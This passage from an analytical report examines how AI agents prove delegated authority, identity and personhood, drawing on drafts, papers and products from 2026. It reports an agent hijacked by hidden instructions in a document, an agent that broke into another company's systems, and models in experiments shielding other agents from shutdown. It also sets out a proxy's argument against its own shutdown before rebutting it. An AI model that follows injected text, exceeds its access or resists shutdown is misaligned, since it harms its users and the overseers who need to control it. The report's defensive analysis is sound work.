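These designs suit sales, in which a merchant signs an order and verifies a payment. Omar's agent sells nothing, so AP2 has no role for it. Omar's agent could still use Priya's open mandate as evidence that she wants a room, if her assistant showed it the mandate.

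### Instructions and current authority

Priya usually reaches her assistant through an operator, the company that deploys the assistant and writes its standing instructions. The operator might replace those instructions after Priya has approved them. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) proposes a receipt that would expose the change.

The operator first shows Priya its instructions, along with the proposed permissions, prohibitions and time limits. She signs a receipt that contains all of these and a hash of the instructions. The receipt then goes into an append-only log, where anyone can detect a deleted or altered entry. The assistant may not act until the log has confirmed the receipt. If the operator later changes the instructions, their hash will no longer match the one in the receipt.

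A receipt can also list who may instruct the assistant. Such a list could have stopped Ben's assistant from obeying the hidden instructions in a stranger's document, if the software had correctly recorded where the instructions came from. Another optional field ties the receipt to a measurement of the running model. The receipt does not show whether Priya understood what she signed.

Permissions can also go out of date without anyone tampering with them. *Provable Authority*, by Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a finance director who still holds a delegation that the company has since amended. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues are executives of ChainIT, and the paper describes the company's own system, the Authority Protocol. The protocol treats an agent's credential as evidence that someone once granted authority. Before each action, it checks the organisation's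 current record of who may do what, within what limits and with whose approval. It can use a recent copy of that record for low-risk transactions, but riskier ones may need a live check.

The protocol also reserves part of a limit before the agent acts. Suppose a department has $2,000 left for travel and two agents each want to spend $1,500. If both read the balance before either pays, each sees enough money, and together they spend $3,000. If the system sets aside $1,500 for whichever agent asks first, the other finds only $500 left and has to stop. The successful agent then receives a credential that works once, for one exact transaction. Changing the amount or payee changes the transaction's hash, so the credential no longer works.

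The designs differ mainly in what they bind together:

| Design | What it binds together | Problem it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated delegation | A user, an agent and a list of permissions | An agent that nobody appointed |
| Payment mandates | An agent's key, the user's conditions and an exact order | A purchase the user did not approve |
| Delegation receipts | Permissions, the operator's instructions and a logged time | An operator that departs from what the user approved |
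| Authority Protocol | An organisation's current rules, a reserved amount and one transaction | Outdated authority and limits that several agents exceed together |

Only the Authority Protocol reserves capacity in this way. A similar mechanism could in principle limit how many favours agents request for one person, but the protocol depends on an organisation that keeps an up-to-date record of authority, and a private traveller such as Priya has no such organisation.

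### Chains of delegation

Agents often pass work to other agents. Priya's assistant might leave the accommodation to a hotel agent, which might ask a scheduling agent to negotiate with Omar's agent. Omar's agent then receives a request from software that Priya has never heard of, and needs evidence of each delegation linking that software to her.

Each step should narrow the authority or leave it unchanged. Suppose Priya lets her assistant spend $400 on the trip, and the assistant lets the hotel agent spend $150 on one room. The hotel agent may let the scheduling agent ask others to wait, but not spend money. If it lets the scheduling agent spend $200, Omar's agent should reject that step, even though the hotel agent's signature is genuine.

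Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, reviewed about 80 sources in April 2026 and found no deployed standard for verifying delegation over several steps. They concluded that OAuth handles a single step well, but not a chain. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation*, an IETF draft from August 2026, explains part of the difficulty. Existing bearer tokens typically carry a fixed list of permissions. Often only the issuer's own policy prevents a later agent from getting more authority than an earlier one, and the recipient cannot confirm from the token that the issuer applied that policy.

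The gap still appears to be open in December 2026. Version 0.2 of AP2 does not specify delegation between agents, and Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that no protocol for identifying agents across organisations had been adopted.

Some designs would close part of the gap. Nelson's draft lets an agent issue a narrower receipt that names its parent receipt, and the recipient checks that the narrower one grants nothing beyond what the parent does. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey from November, describes research systems that issue tokens whose permissions an agent can reduce but not expand. Someone could therefore build a verifiable chain of delegation, but Omar's agent cannot expect a stranger's agent to have one in a format that Omar's agent understands.

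Even a perfect chain limits only what each agent may do on its own. If Priya's assistant gives ten hotel agents permission to spend $150 each, each permission is within her $400 limit, but together they allow $1,500. Zhou and Zhang's Bounded Agents system keeps a history of actions and budgets for this reason. EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for payment cards, has drafted a framework in which payment companies would share a record of what a consumer has authorised, including budgets that cover several purchases. Neither counts how many people have given something up for Priya, so her ten hotel agents could each ask a different traveller's agent to leave a room open.

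When an agent serves several people, a website may be unable to block one of them without blocking the rest. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* (2026) describes Cloudflare's example of Ezra, an assistant who runs errands for four clients. If a bank catches one client guessing passwords, it can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three. Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity propose letting websites tell an agent's users apart, with different levels of identification for different purposes.

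The same problem arises when one client withdraws permission. VERA, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, keeps a shared agent's access open as long as one independent line of authorisation remains. If Priya and her brother both appointed a hotel agent and Priya dismisses it, the agent may still work for her brother. Omar's agent therefore has to determine which of them a request is for.

### Standards in late 2026

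The IETF, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has working groups on OAuth and on identifying running software. According to Flanagan's *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), the two groups held a joint session at IETF 127 in San Francisco and discussed how loosely people have distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it. A service that knows only which program sent a request cannot tell Priya's copy of the assistant from anyone else's.

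IETF 127 also had a session on auditing agents that act for users across several services. Kühlewind (2026) had proposed such a session in May, in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, and the IETF had declined the request in July. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (IETF, 2026), a draft from May, describes records that could let investigators reconstruct the whole chain from a user's intention to an agent's action. These records might help to identify a fraudster, but only after Omar has lost the room.

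These drafts and Nelson's are Internet-Drafts, working documents valid for at most six months, rather than finished standards. The May version of Nelson's draft expired on 22 November.

In February, the US federal standards institute, NIST (2026), published a concept paper to ask how organisations identify and authorise agents. NIST received about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026). That autumn, NIST was still looking for baseline requirements, including how to tell agents from people and how to establish delegation. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), now offers a summary of the comments and invites further feedback on a rolling basis.

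The OpenID Foundation has published a white paper on identity management for AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine mentions OIDC-A, a draft extension that would add information about agents and delegation chains to OpenID Connect. The foundation's IPSIE project aims to make company logins work more consistently. ITmedia's *今の認証セキュリティでAIエージェントの普及を支えられるか* reports that if an attacker takes over an employee's account, IPSIE's rules for ending sessions and cancelling tokens would also cut off agents acting for that employee.

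The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a working group on agent authentication in April and took contributions from Google and Mastercard, including AP2. The International Telecommunication Union launched a group on human and agent identity in July, but it only prepares material for standards bodies.

Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports a November assessment of existing government systems by Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank. She found them strong at confirming the identity of a person who approves an action, partly able to establish whom an agent acts for, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. A way to confirm that an agent has the authority to take a particular action was still "to be built".

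Companies have started work before the standards are finished. Meta and the software company Sierra published a first draft of a Personal Agent Protocol in October 2026. Help Net Security reports that Envoy, a product that supports the protocol, lets an agent hold a flight fare overnight and ask the customer for approval in the morning. This resembles Priya's request, except that the airline has agreed to offer the service, while Omar's agent has no such arrangement with Priya and would be doing her a favour.

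### When the credentials check out

A credential can pass every check and still mislead the relying agent. A thief who copies a bearer token can use it until it expires or someone cancels it. AP2 and the Personal Agent Protocol make theft harder by requiring the agent to sign with its own key. But an attacker who takes control of the agent can usually make it sign, so Ben's hijacked assistant would pass these checks unless its requests exceeded its permissions.

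Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys instead of giving each agent its own. If one of those agents misuses the key, nobody can tell from the signature which one did it.

An eavesdropper may also record a valid message and send it again, which is called a replay. AP2's sample closed mandate includes a random number and the intended recipient, which help the merchant reject a copy. A dishonest agent can still try to reuse its own genuine permission. AP2 forbids it to present an open mandate again unless the earlier attempt failed, but someone has to detect violations. A card network can count the payments that pass through it, but nobody sees all the requests if Priya's assistant asks 40 travellers' agents to leave a room open. Each agent sees only a valid request for one room.

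Cancellation often takes effect late. If Priya dismisses her assistant at noon and its token lasts until midnight, the assistant can keep claiming to represent her for 12 hours to agents that check only the expiry time. Shorter-lived tokens reduce the delay but need more frequent renewal. Checking a token's status live with the provider reduces it further, but the agent doing the check must be able to reach the provider. South and colleagues warn that when an agent saves time by presenting its tokens without the full login process, the recipient has less assurance that they are current.

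A delegated agent can also keep working after the agent that appointed it has revised its plan, as Zhou and Zhang point out. Priya might call off her trip at two o'clock, and at four the scheduling agent might still ask Omar's agent for the room.

A credential is also only as reliable as the identity check behind it. South and colleagues allow an email account to establish the user's identity, as many apps do today. An adversary can create an email account for an invented patient, register an agent under it and sign a delegation token as the patient. All three tokens would be genuine, but the provider would know only that somebody controls the account.

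How much this matters depends on how many false claimants the provider turns away. Suppose there are 20 false claimants for every genuine one, as in the key illustration, so a claim has a 1 in 21 chance of being true. If the provider issues tokens to everyone who asks, a token leaves that chance unchanged. If it issues them to every genuine claimant but only one in ten false ones, two false claimants have tokens for each genuine one, and a claim backed by a token has a 1 in 3 chance of being true. The first agent would then let a claimant with a token use the key first if it gave the person a weight above 3, rather than above 21.

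Anyone can create keys and sign tokens, so an adversary who cannot get past a careful provider could set up their own and have it vouch for a thousand invented travellers. The IETF's August draft notes that two organisations whose agents meet generally have no prior agreement about whose credentials to accept. Omar's agent could accept credentials only from a short list of well-known providers, but it would then turn away honest people who use other providers.

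Stricter identity checks also reduce privacy. South and colleagues warn that a provider involved in every login can follow a person's agents from one service to another. Flanagan gives the example of someone whose agent looks for a flight that suits her medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. Flanagan adds that a service can often confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it. Omar's agent doesn't need Priya's name either, as long as it can tell that a real person appointed the assistant to make this request.

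### Permissions and losses

These credentials record what an agent may do because engineers built them to control access. Eichholtzer recommends that each grant of authority name the principal, the agent and whoever granted the authority. It should also record the permitted acts and their limits, how long the grant lasts, and whether the agent may act alone or delegate further. The records that Blackburn and colleagues describe for agents add details such as permitted payees and spending limits. Neither list includes what the principal would lose if the agent failed.

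A guesthouse taking a booking needs to know that Priya's assistant is allowed to book and pay, but it doesn't need to know why she is travelling. Omar's agent, however, is deciding whether to give something up for her, and that decision depends largely on what she stands to lose.

The spending limit is an unreliable measure of need, even though people tend to authorise more money for things they value more. Priya might authorise $150 for a holiday she would hardly miss, while a poorer traveller authorises $60 for the only room near the hospital where his father is having surgery. An agent that relied on the limit would favour Priya. It would also be easy to deceive, because a person can sign a permission to spend $10,000 and lose no money if their own agent never buys anything.

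Designers could add a field for the expected loss, since AP2 already lets them define new kinds of conditions. Priya's signature would then show that she approved the figure, which would stop her assistant from exaggerating it without her knowledge. But if Priya herself exaggerated the figure, it would pass the same checks as an accurate one.

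## Attesting the running agent and proving a unique human

Priya's delegation token shows that she gave certain permissions to an assistant with a particular identifier. It does not show that the software now writing to Omar's agent is the assistant she chose, because someone may have altered or replaced it. "Priya" could also be one of forty accounts belonging to the same collector. Identifiers and attestation address the first problem, and personhood credentials address the second.

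### Recognising the same agent

People can mean different things by "the same agent". Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the agent that a company builds from it by adding instructions and tools, and each copy running on a particular server. Priya's assistant may share its model with many unrelated agents, and thousands of copies of the assistant may run at once.

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed giving identifiers to individual instances of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Others would use the identifier to find information they need before dealing with the system, such as its safety certifications or whom to contact if it malfunctions.

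Several registries for agents now exist or are in draft. ERC-8004, whose ratings proved easy to fake, also maps agents to their public keys and network addresses, according to Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry*. IETF's *Agent Identity Registry* (May 2026), a draft, would let competing registrars enrol agents. It would give agents with security hardware the highest level of trust and software-only agents a lower one. A registry entry can help Omar's agent recognise the same key tomorrow, but it doesn't prove what software is using the key.

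Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, try to fill this gap without special hardware. Their ABCD framework records four things about an agent:

- **A**, the algorithm, including a hash of the model's weights;
- **B**, its behaviour over time;
- **C**, its cryptographic key;
- **D**, the delegation from its human owner.

If an operator secretly swaps the model, the hash of the weights changes, but outsiders cannot recalculate it because the operator does not disclose the weights after deployment. The framework therefore checks for changes in behaviour. In one example, an agent's record specifies response times under 200 milliseconds, but over 30 days its responses take 220. This raises a warning, although a busy server could also cause the delay.

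Ramil and colleagues prove that their method detects a swap if at least one monitored measure moves beyond its tolerance. A replacement that answers at the usual speed but exaggerates its user's needs would pass, unless somebody monitors for exaggeration. Omar's agent would also need someone else's records of Priya's assistant, since it has never dealt with that assistant.

The paper's proof of its "Sybil and Impersonation Resistance" theorem covers only impersonation. An adversary without an agent's private key cannot pass as that agent, but can still register a thousand new agents. Ramil and colleagues rely on the cost of registration to prevent this, but a small fee would not be enough.

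### Measuring the software

Attestation is cryptographic evidence of what software is running and in what environment. Remote attestation lets someone check that evidence from another machine. It usually relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that is meant to keep out all other software on the machine, including the operating system. If Priya's assistant ran in one, the check would work roughly as follows:

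1. The processor loads the assistant's code into the protected area and calculates a hash of it, called the measurement.
2. Omar's agent sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old recording.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the number with a key that its manufacturer vouches for.
4. Omar's agent checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value, which the assistant's publisher has announced.

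If someone has changed a line of the code, the measurement no longer matches. The assistant can also keep its private key inside the protected area, which makes the key hard to steal and use elsewhere. Otsuka and colleagues describe CrossGuard, a system that ties an agent's identity to its protected area in this way and lets Intel and AMD processors verify each other.

A matching measurement identifies the running program but doesn't show that its claims are true. An adversary could write an assistant that invents patients, publish its expected measurement and pass every check. Many assistants are small programs that send text to a model on an AI company's servers, and measuring such a program provides no information about the model unless the company also attests to its servers.

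The hardware can fail too. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract the keys that Intel processors used to sign their measurements. In 2025, another team used an attack called TEE.fail to extract such keys from newer processors by attaching a device to the computer's memory. Anyone who has such a key can sign false measurements until the manufacturer revokes the key. The 2025 attack requires physical access to the machine, which is a serious obstacle for an outsider who wants to tamper with Priya's assistant in a guarded data centre. But an adversary who wants to make false claims can extract a key from their own computer.

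### Hijacked agents and identical copies

Suppose the hardware works perfectly and Ben's hijacked scheduling assistant runs in a protected area. Its measurement still matches, because the attacker's instructions were text that the assistant read, and they didn't change its code.

Otsuka and colleagues call this the semantic intent gap. Cryptography can confirm that the right program is running with the right permissions, but it cannot confirm that the program is still pursuing its user's aims. They consider two partial remedies:

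- **Behavioural contracts** attach rules to an agent's identity and stop it when it breaks one. A contract might stop Ben's assistant from reserving fifty rooms, but it would not help if the attacker wanted one room and Ben's rules allowed one.
- **SVIP**, a protocol for verifying a model's output, turns the model's internal activity into a signal that shows which model produced an answer. It could reveal that an operator had swapped the model. But a hijacked model is still the same model, so SVIP would not reveal the hijacking.

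The report also treats hijacking as part of an identity-integrity gap, because the identity system cannot detect that someone else has taken control. Copying is part of the same gap, because an operator can run one agent identity as hundreds of simultaneous copies, each with the same credential, and use them to inflate a vote or a reputation score. Tying the credential to one protected area makes copying more expensive, but the operator can still set up more protected areas on more machines.

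Honest copies of an agent also look identical to a relying agent. Suppose forty people use the same popular assistant and each asks for a pair of rare shoes. All forty copies produce the same measurement, and so would forty copies run by one collector. Attestation cannot distinguish forty customers from one, because the software is the same in both cases.

### One credential per person

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real and distinct human without naming them. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two main requirements. An issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential, and the holder uses a different pseudonym at each service, so that neither the issuer nor the services can link the holder's activities. The issuer may be a government or another trusted institution, and it need not use biometrics.

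A zero-knowledge proof makes this possible by letting someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Priya could prove that she holds one of an issuer's valid credentials without revealing which one, and the guesthouse would see only the pseudonym she uses there. If she came back with a second agent, the guesthouse would see the same pseudonym.

Checking for unique humans limits multiplied claims. In the example of the key, ten accounts with a combined weight of 1.1 won first use. If the accounts had to show personhood credentials and all ten showed the same pseudonym, the agent could count them as one. Their weight would fall to 0.11, well below the 1 needed to go first. Likewise, the collector's forty bots would together have one customer's claim to the shoes.

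However, the pseudonyms that protect Priya's privacy also limit the counting. If her assistants ask forty travellers' agents to leave a room open, and each agent counts as a separate service, the agents see forty unrelated pseudonyms. One solution would be to tie the pseudonym to an occasion, such as all requests for rooms in one town on one night. The forty agents could then compare pseudonyms and find the repetition, but they would also learn that the same person had approached all of them, which the original design was meant to hide.

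The credential also has to come from the person who would bear the loss. An honest assistant at a clinic may speak for ten patients, and counting only its operator would treat their ten claims as one. The operator's credential is also no evidence that any of the patients exists.

### Lending proof of personhood to an agent

The best-known attempt to put this into practice for agents comes from World (formerly Worldcoin), a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI. People usually get its credential, World ID, through a device called the Orb. According to World's description in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb photographs a person's eyes and face, turns the images into an iris code and checks that the person has never enrolled. The credential is then stored on the person's phone.

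In March 2026, World launched a test version of AgentKit, which lets people with a World ID delegate it to AI agents. Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility* reports that World gave Moltbook as an example of the problem, where a few people had used large numbers of agents to promote particular crypto tokens. U.Today's *World Launches AgentKit Beta to Bring Human Identity Verification to AI Agents* explains that one person may delegate to several agents, but a website can recognise that they all come from the same person. The site can then set its limits per person rather than per agent.

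AgentKit builds on x402, a system that agents use to make small payments to websites. Dominik Clemente, an engineer at the World Foundation, argues in DL Research's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human* that payments alone cannot distribute scarce goods fairly. A ticket tout with enough money can pay for all his bots. Clemente has an interest in the product, but his argument matches Friedman and Resnick's objection to charging for names.

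Browserbase, which rents out web browsers for agents, says it checks the proof against AgentBook, a public record that links crypto wallets to verified humans. The person first registers a wallet there. When the agent asks for a browser, it signs a message with the wallet's key. Browserbase confirms that the message has not expired, works out which wallet signed it and looks that wallet up in AgentBook.

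These steps establish that the wallet belongs to a registered human, but not what that human asked the agent to do. The Paypers' *Tools for Humanity's AgentKit verifies humans in AI commerce* reports that the chief product officer of Tools for Humanity, World's developer, compared AgentKit to a power of attorney. But a power of attorney normally states which acts it covers, and Browserbase's check includes no such statement. Priya's assistant would pass even if it asked for six rooms when she wanted one. Browserbase also checks the proof only at the start of a session, then treats the session as verified until it ends.

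World has since made AgentKit available to individuals who use agents such as Claude Code and Codex, according to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans behind AI*. In October 2026 it introduced tools for banks that combine proof of personhood with agent verification (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*).

### Binding a face to a task

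With AgentKit, anyone who obtains the wallet's key can use the proof. *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar, August 2026) proposes a framework called BIND, which instead ties each delegation to a fresh scan of the person's face. BIND also covers the agent's identifier and the limits of the task, which AgentKit leaves out.

BIND has to cope with the fact that two scans of the same face never match exactly. It does so with an error-correcting code, which adds enough repetition to a message for a reader to recover it when some bits are wrong. In a much simplified version, suppose the agent's identifier and task come to just two bits, 0 and 1, and the code repeats each bit five times:

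| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Message with repetition | 00000 11111 |
| Priya's face, scanned today | 10110 01011 |
| Token: the message, flipped wherever the face has a 1 | 10110 10100 |
| Priya's face, stored when she enrolled | 10010 01011 |
| Token, flipped back using the stored face | 00100 11111 |

One bit in the last row is wrong because the two scans differ in one place. But most bits in the first group are 0 and all bits in the second are 1, so the provider still recovers the message. A stranger's face would differ in so many places that the provider couldn't recover it. The real system uses a stronger code that tolerates errors in about 14% of the bits, and a hash confirms that the recovered message is correct.

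The best version recognised 96% of genuine matches in one set of photographs and accepted no strangers. With the same settings, it recognised 93% in a second set and accepted about one stranger in 800. In a third set, it recognised 89%. The system therefore rejected 4% to 11% of genuine attempts, and those users would need to scan again or prove who they were another way.

For Omar's agent, a successful check would be good evidence that Priya approved this assistant for this task. But in Benjamin and colleagues' design, the identity provider stores each enrolled face unencrypted unless the designer adds protection, and it logs who authorised what so that investigators can check later. If the assistant passes part of the job to another agent, Priya has to scan her face again, so they suggest requiring a scan only for critical tasks. They also defer a more rigorous security analysis. The design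 assumes that a provider has already enrolled the users, so it can help count people only if the provider enrols each person once.

### Credentials for sale

Clemente says proof of personhood provides "absolute uniqueness". The iris check may stop a person from enrolling twice, but it cannot stop them from later giving the credential to someone else.

People have sold proof-of-human credentials in at least one documented case. In May 2023, before Worldcoin's official launch, a Chinese news outlet reported that people in China, where the company did not operate, were buying access from people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Founder’s Worldcoin Reportedly Perpetuates Black Market for Iris Data* reports prices as low as $30. The company replied that the sellers were transferring verified World IDs, not iris scans, and put the number at "a few hundred instances", at a time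 when about 1.7 million people had enrolled. The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023) reports that the company acknowledged the problem and announced measures to contain it, including sign-up codes that change and a way for people to recover their World IDs.

Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics* reports a later allegation of far lower prices, in which the crypto investigator ZachXBT shared a screenshot of verified accounts on sale for as little as $0.50. This is weaker evidence, because an advertisement does not prove that the accounts worked or that anyone bought them.

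These prices set the cost of a multiplied claim. Suppose the shoe collector makes $50 on each pair he resells. Forty credentials at $30 each cost him $1,200, and forty pairs bring in $2,000, so he makes $800 at the first sale. Unless someone cancels the credentials, he can reuse them at later sales and keep the whole $2,000 each time. At $0.50 each, the forty credentials would cost him only $20. If he made only $20 on each pair, credentials at $30 would deter him if he planned to use them at one sale, but not at two. Whether the price of a personhood credential deters false claims therefore depends on how much a claimant can gain over the credential's whole life.

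Some people may lend a credential without selling it. The reseller paid Dana and the forty-nine others to sign up agents, and each of them could honestly prove that they are a unique human. Requiring a face scan for each task would make buying a credential less useful, because the buyer would need the seller's face every time, but the reseller could still pay Dana for another scan.

A scan also can't show that someone took part freely. An employer or a violent partner could force someone to enrol, and the credential would look the same as any other. Organisers can also use vulnerable people. Morse's *Grifters reportedly scammed Worldcoin out of almost $700,000 in crypto* describes DL News reporting that a group in Berlin paid refugees, homeless people and people with addictions to enrol and hand over their reward tokens. New users got 10 tokens, worth little more than $110 at their highest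 price. If the group took only these rewards, it would have needed roughly 6,000 people to make its reported profit. The group wanted the tokens, and the reports don't say that it kept the credentials, but someone could use the same method to collect credentials.

### People without credentials

A relying agent that trusts only credentials ignores everyone who cannot get one. The AgentKit test version requires a scan by an Orb. Several countries have banned or investigated World's iris scans over privacy, according to OECD's *Worldcoin's AI Iris-Scan Crypto Faces Global Bans Over Privacy Breaches* (2025). In October 2025 the Philippine privacy authority ordered Tools for Humanity to stop processing data, and the company said it would appeal, according to Biometric Update. Clemente says future versions of AgentKit will accept other evidence, such as passports with a readable chip. That would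 help people in countries without Orbs only if they have such a passport.

Young children and some incapacitated adults need another person to act for them, so credentials no longer match people one to one. Suppose a mother asks for clinic appointments for three sick children, who have no credentials of their own. If she presents hers three times, she looks like someone claiming three appointments for one person, but if the clinic's agent makes an exception for parents, an adversary can request appointments for children who don't exist.

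Otsuka and colleagues see the same problem in credentials for agents. Companies can afford staff to manage credentials, while hobbyists and small organisations often cannot, so a rule that blocks every agent without them shuts out people with few resources as well as dishonest ones. They add that employees whose agents are blocked may move them to unofficial channels, where nobody can monitor them.

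Credentials can also expose the people who have them. An IETF glossary defines unlinkability as the property that a verifier cannot connect several interactions or credentials from the same agent. Zero-knowledge proofs can hide what a credential contains, but each check still leaves a record of when it happened and who asked for it. Otsuka and colleagues warn that enough of these records can reveal a pattern of behaviour. AgentKit's payments add another risk because x402 leaves a public trail of transactions. For convenience, Browserbase lets users pay and prove personhood with the same wallet. If they do, anybody can connect those payments to a single verified human, though not directly to a name. Using separate wallets for payment and proof of personhood avoids this.

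### Tracing an owner afterwards

All of these checks happen before the relying agent gives anything up. An alternative is to let some false claims through and find the people responsible later.

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that the evidence needed to identify an agent's owner usually exists but is split between two parties. The victim sees what the agent did but not whose it was. The AI company whose model the agent uses has a log of the conversation and knows which account paid for it, but doesn't know that anything went wrong. When an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face detected the attack on its own, but nobody identified the source until OpenAI's separate investigation of its own tests connected with Hugging Face's.

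Chocron and colleagues propose joining the two halves with a canary, a distinctive signal that an investigator places where the agent will read it. Suppose police suspect a bot of inventing patients to get clinic appointments. With the clinic's help, they send the bot a reply containing an unusual reference code, and the bot passes the reply to its model. The police then ask AI companies to search their logs for that code within a few minutes of the message, and a match leads them to the account behind the bot.

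A careful fraudster could delete unusual codes or rephrase every message before the model sees it. To counter this, Chocron and colleagues hide the signal in information that the agent needs, such as a web page's particular combination of subject, layout and style. If the fraudster removes that information, the agent can no longer do its job properly. In their tests, codes worked almost perfectly when operators didn't try to hide, and signals hidden in needed information also survived attempts to remove them.

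The method covers only agents whose model runs on a company's servers. Chocron and colleagues argue that this includes most capable agents, even malicious ones, because using a company's model is easier and gives better results. But fraudsters who run a model on their own computers leave no log to search. The method also requires an AI company that keeps logs and cooperates honestly, and an investigator with the authority to ask, so Omar's agent could not use it by itself.

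Tracing deters a false claim only if the liar's expected penalty exceeds the gain. Suppose a false claim wins a hotel room worth $90 to the liar. Victims discover one lie in ten and report half of those, and investigators trace four out of five reported cases. The chance of getting caught is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4%, so the penalty has to exceed $90 ÷ 0.04 = $2,250. Perfect tracing would lower this only to $1,800, whereas doubling the share of lies that victims discover would lower it to $1,125. Better tracing is therefore of limited use when the agent that gave up the room never learns that the claimant represented no one.

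The penalty also has to reach the right person. If an AI company closes a fraudster's account, he loses very little if he can open another. Tools for Humanity says websites can block a person who misuses AgentKit. This is a heavier penalty because the person cannot simply enrol again, but anyone who can buy another World ID for $30 can get around it. Tracing may also lead to whoever sold the credential, or to Ben, whose assistant was hijacked, rather than to the liar. Tracing deters best when the liar has a business, a licence or a long-standing account to lose. The risk of exposure may be enough to stop a company from letting its assistants exaggerate their users' needs, but it is much less likely to deter a stranger who intends to lie once and disappear.

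### Comparing the schemes

The table compares these schemes, along with delegation credentials, against the five parts of a proxy claim. "Yes" means the scheme gives good evidence when it works as intended and nobody has sold, lent or stolen the credential. The loss column has the same answer for every scheme, because each identifies people, software or permissions, and none shows what would happen to the person if the request failed.

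| Scheme | The person exists | The person appointed this agent | The appointment covers this matter and is in force | The person would lose the stated amount | Nobody has already counted this person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation credential | If the issuer checks | Yes | Yes, if permissions are precise and up to date | No | Only if the agents use the same account |
| Agent identifier or registry | No | No, unless it includes a delegation | No, unless it includes a delegation | No | No |
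| Remote attestation | No | Partly: shows whether the software has changed | No | No | No |
| Personhood credential | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, where recipients see the same pseudonym |
| AgentKit | Yes | Yes, through a registered wallet | No | No | Yes, where the site can group agents by person |
| Face binding (BIND) | Yes, if the provider enrols real people | Yes | Yes, if the token includes time limits | No | Only if the provider enrols each person once |
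| Tracing through AI companies | No, but may lead to the account behind an invention | No | No | No | Afterwards, if the agents share an account |

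## What the relying agent should protect once a claim is checked

Suppose every check succeeds. A careful identity provider has enrolled Priya, her delegation token is current, her assistant's software is unaltered, and a personhood credential shows that no other agent has asked for a favour in her name. The assistant then tells Omar's agent that losing the guesthouse room would cost her $400, because she would miss a wedding. In fact she is going on holiday, another hotel would suit her nearly as well, and her real loss is about $20.

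No credential can establish how much Priya would mind going without the room, because an issuer can sign only what it can find out. An issuer can't compare her weekend with the room to her weekend without it, since only one of them will happen, and nobody but Priya can observe how much the difference would matter to her.

Signed documents can expose some lies. A hospital could confirm the date of an operation, and a booking site could confirm that other rooms nearby are free. But a guest with a genuine wedding invitation can still exaggerate how much she wants to go.

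Often the relying agent doesn't need the exact amount, because an exaggeration does harm only if it changes the decision. In the illustration with the key, the first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90. It would return the key whether a proxy claimed 90 or 900. The amount matters more when the first agent lets the second go first, because it loses 8 points and saves the second agent 8. If a proxy's user would lose only 2 points by waiting, but the proxy claims 20 and gets to go first, the two parties together end up 6 points worse off.

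In another version of the experiment, Alamdari and colleagues let the first agent carry spare wood and a spare hammer to the factory for the second. Leaving the wood there reduced the first agent's reward by an extra 12 points. When its caring coefficient was high, it made such sacrifices even though the second agent could have done the work itself while losing no more points. The agents' combined reward was highest at a middle value. Exaggeration can have the same effect as too high a coefficient, making the relying agent give up more than the person gains.

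For large favours, the relying agent could therefore ignore the stated amount and use its own estimate, such as what travellers usually lose when they can't get a room in that town. Priya would then gain nothing by exaggerating. But a man whose father is having surgery there would get no more help than a tourist unless he could document the operation.

### A proxy's argument against its own shutdown

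A proxy may also ask other agents to keep it running. Its best argument has four steps:

1. The agent acts for a person.
2. Shutting it down would close its options.
3. The person would therefore lose those options.
4. Others should therefore prevent the shutdown.

In the peer-preservation experiments, some models protected other AI agents from shutdown without hearing any such argument. The argument would give them a reason that sounds considerate. Credentials can establish its first step, and its second step is true of any agent.

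The third step doesn't follow, because the person may be able to get the same options another way. If Priya's assistant stops, she can appoint a different one or book the room herself. She loses the time this takes, any unsaved work, and the effort of switching, such as approving permissions again. Suppose the assistant is arranging a $2,000 trip. Setting up a replacement takes her half an hour, which she values at $10, and meanwhile a $30 discount expires. The shutdown costs her $40, although the assistant could truthfully say it was responsible for a $2,000 trip.

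Some people would lose much more, such as a man who cannot type and depends on an assistant that has learned to interpret his speech. A new assistant might take months to understand him as well. This is a strong reason to preserve the records and settings that another copy would need, but a much weaker reason to keep this particular copy running.

The person may also want the shutdown, or benefit from it. After Ben's assistant was hijacked, it could still prove that he had appointed it, even though that was when he most needed somebody to stop it.

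Even when the person would lose something important, the fourth step goes too far. A relying agent can protect the person in less drastic ways:

- **Notice:** it tells the person, and whoever ordered the shutdown, which tasks are outstanding and when they are due.
- **Saved work:** it keeps drafts, receipts and deadlines where the person can retrieve them.
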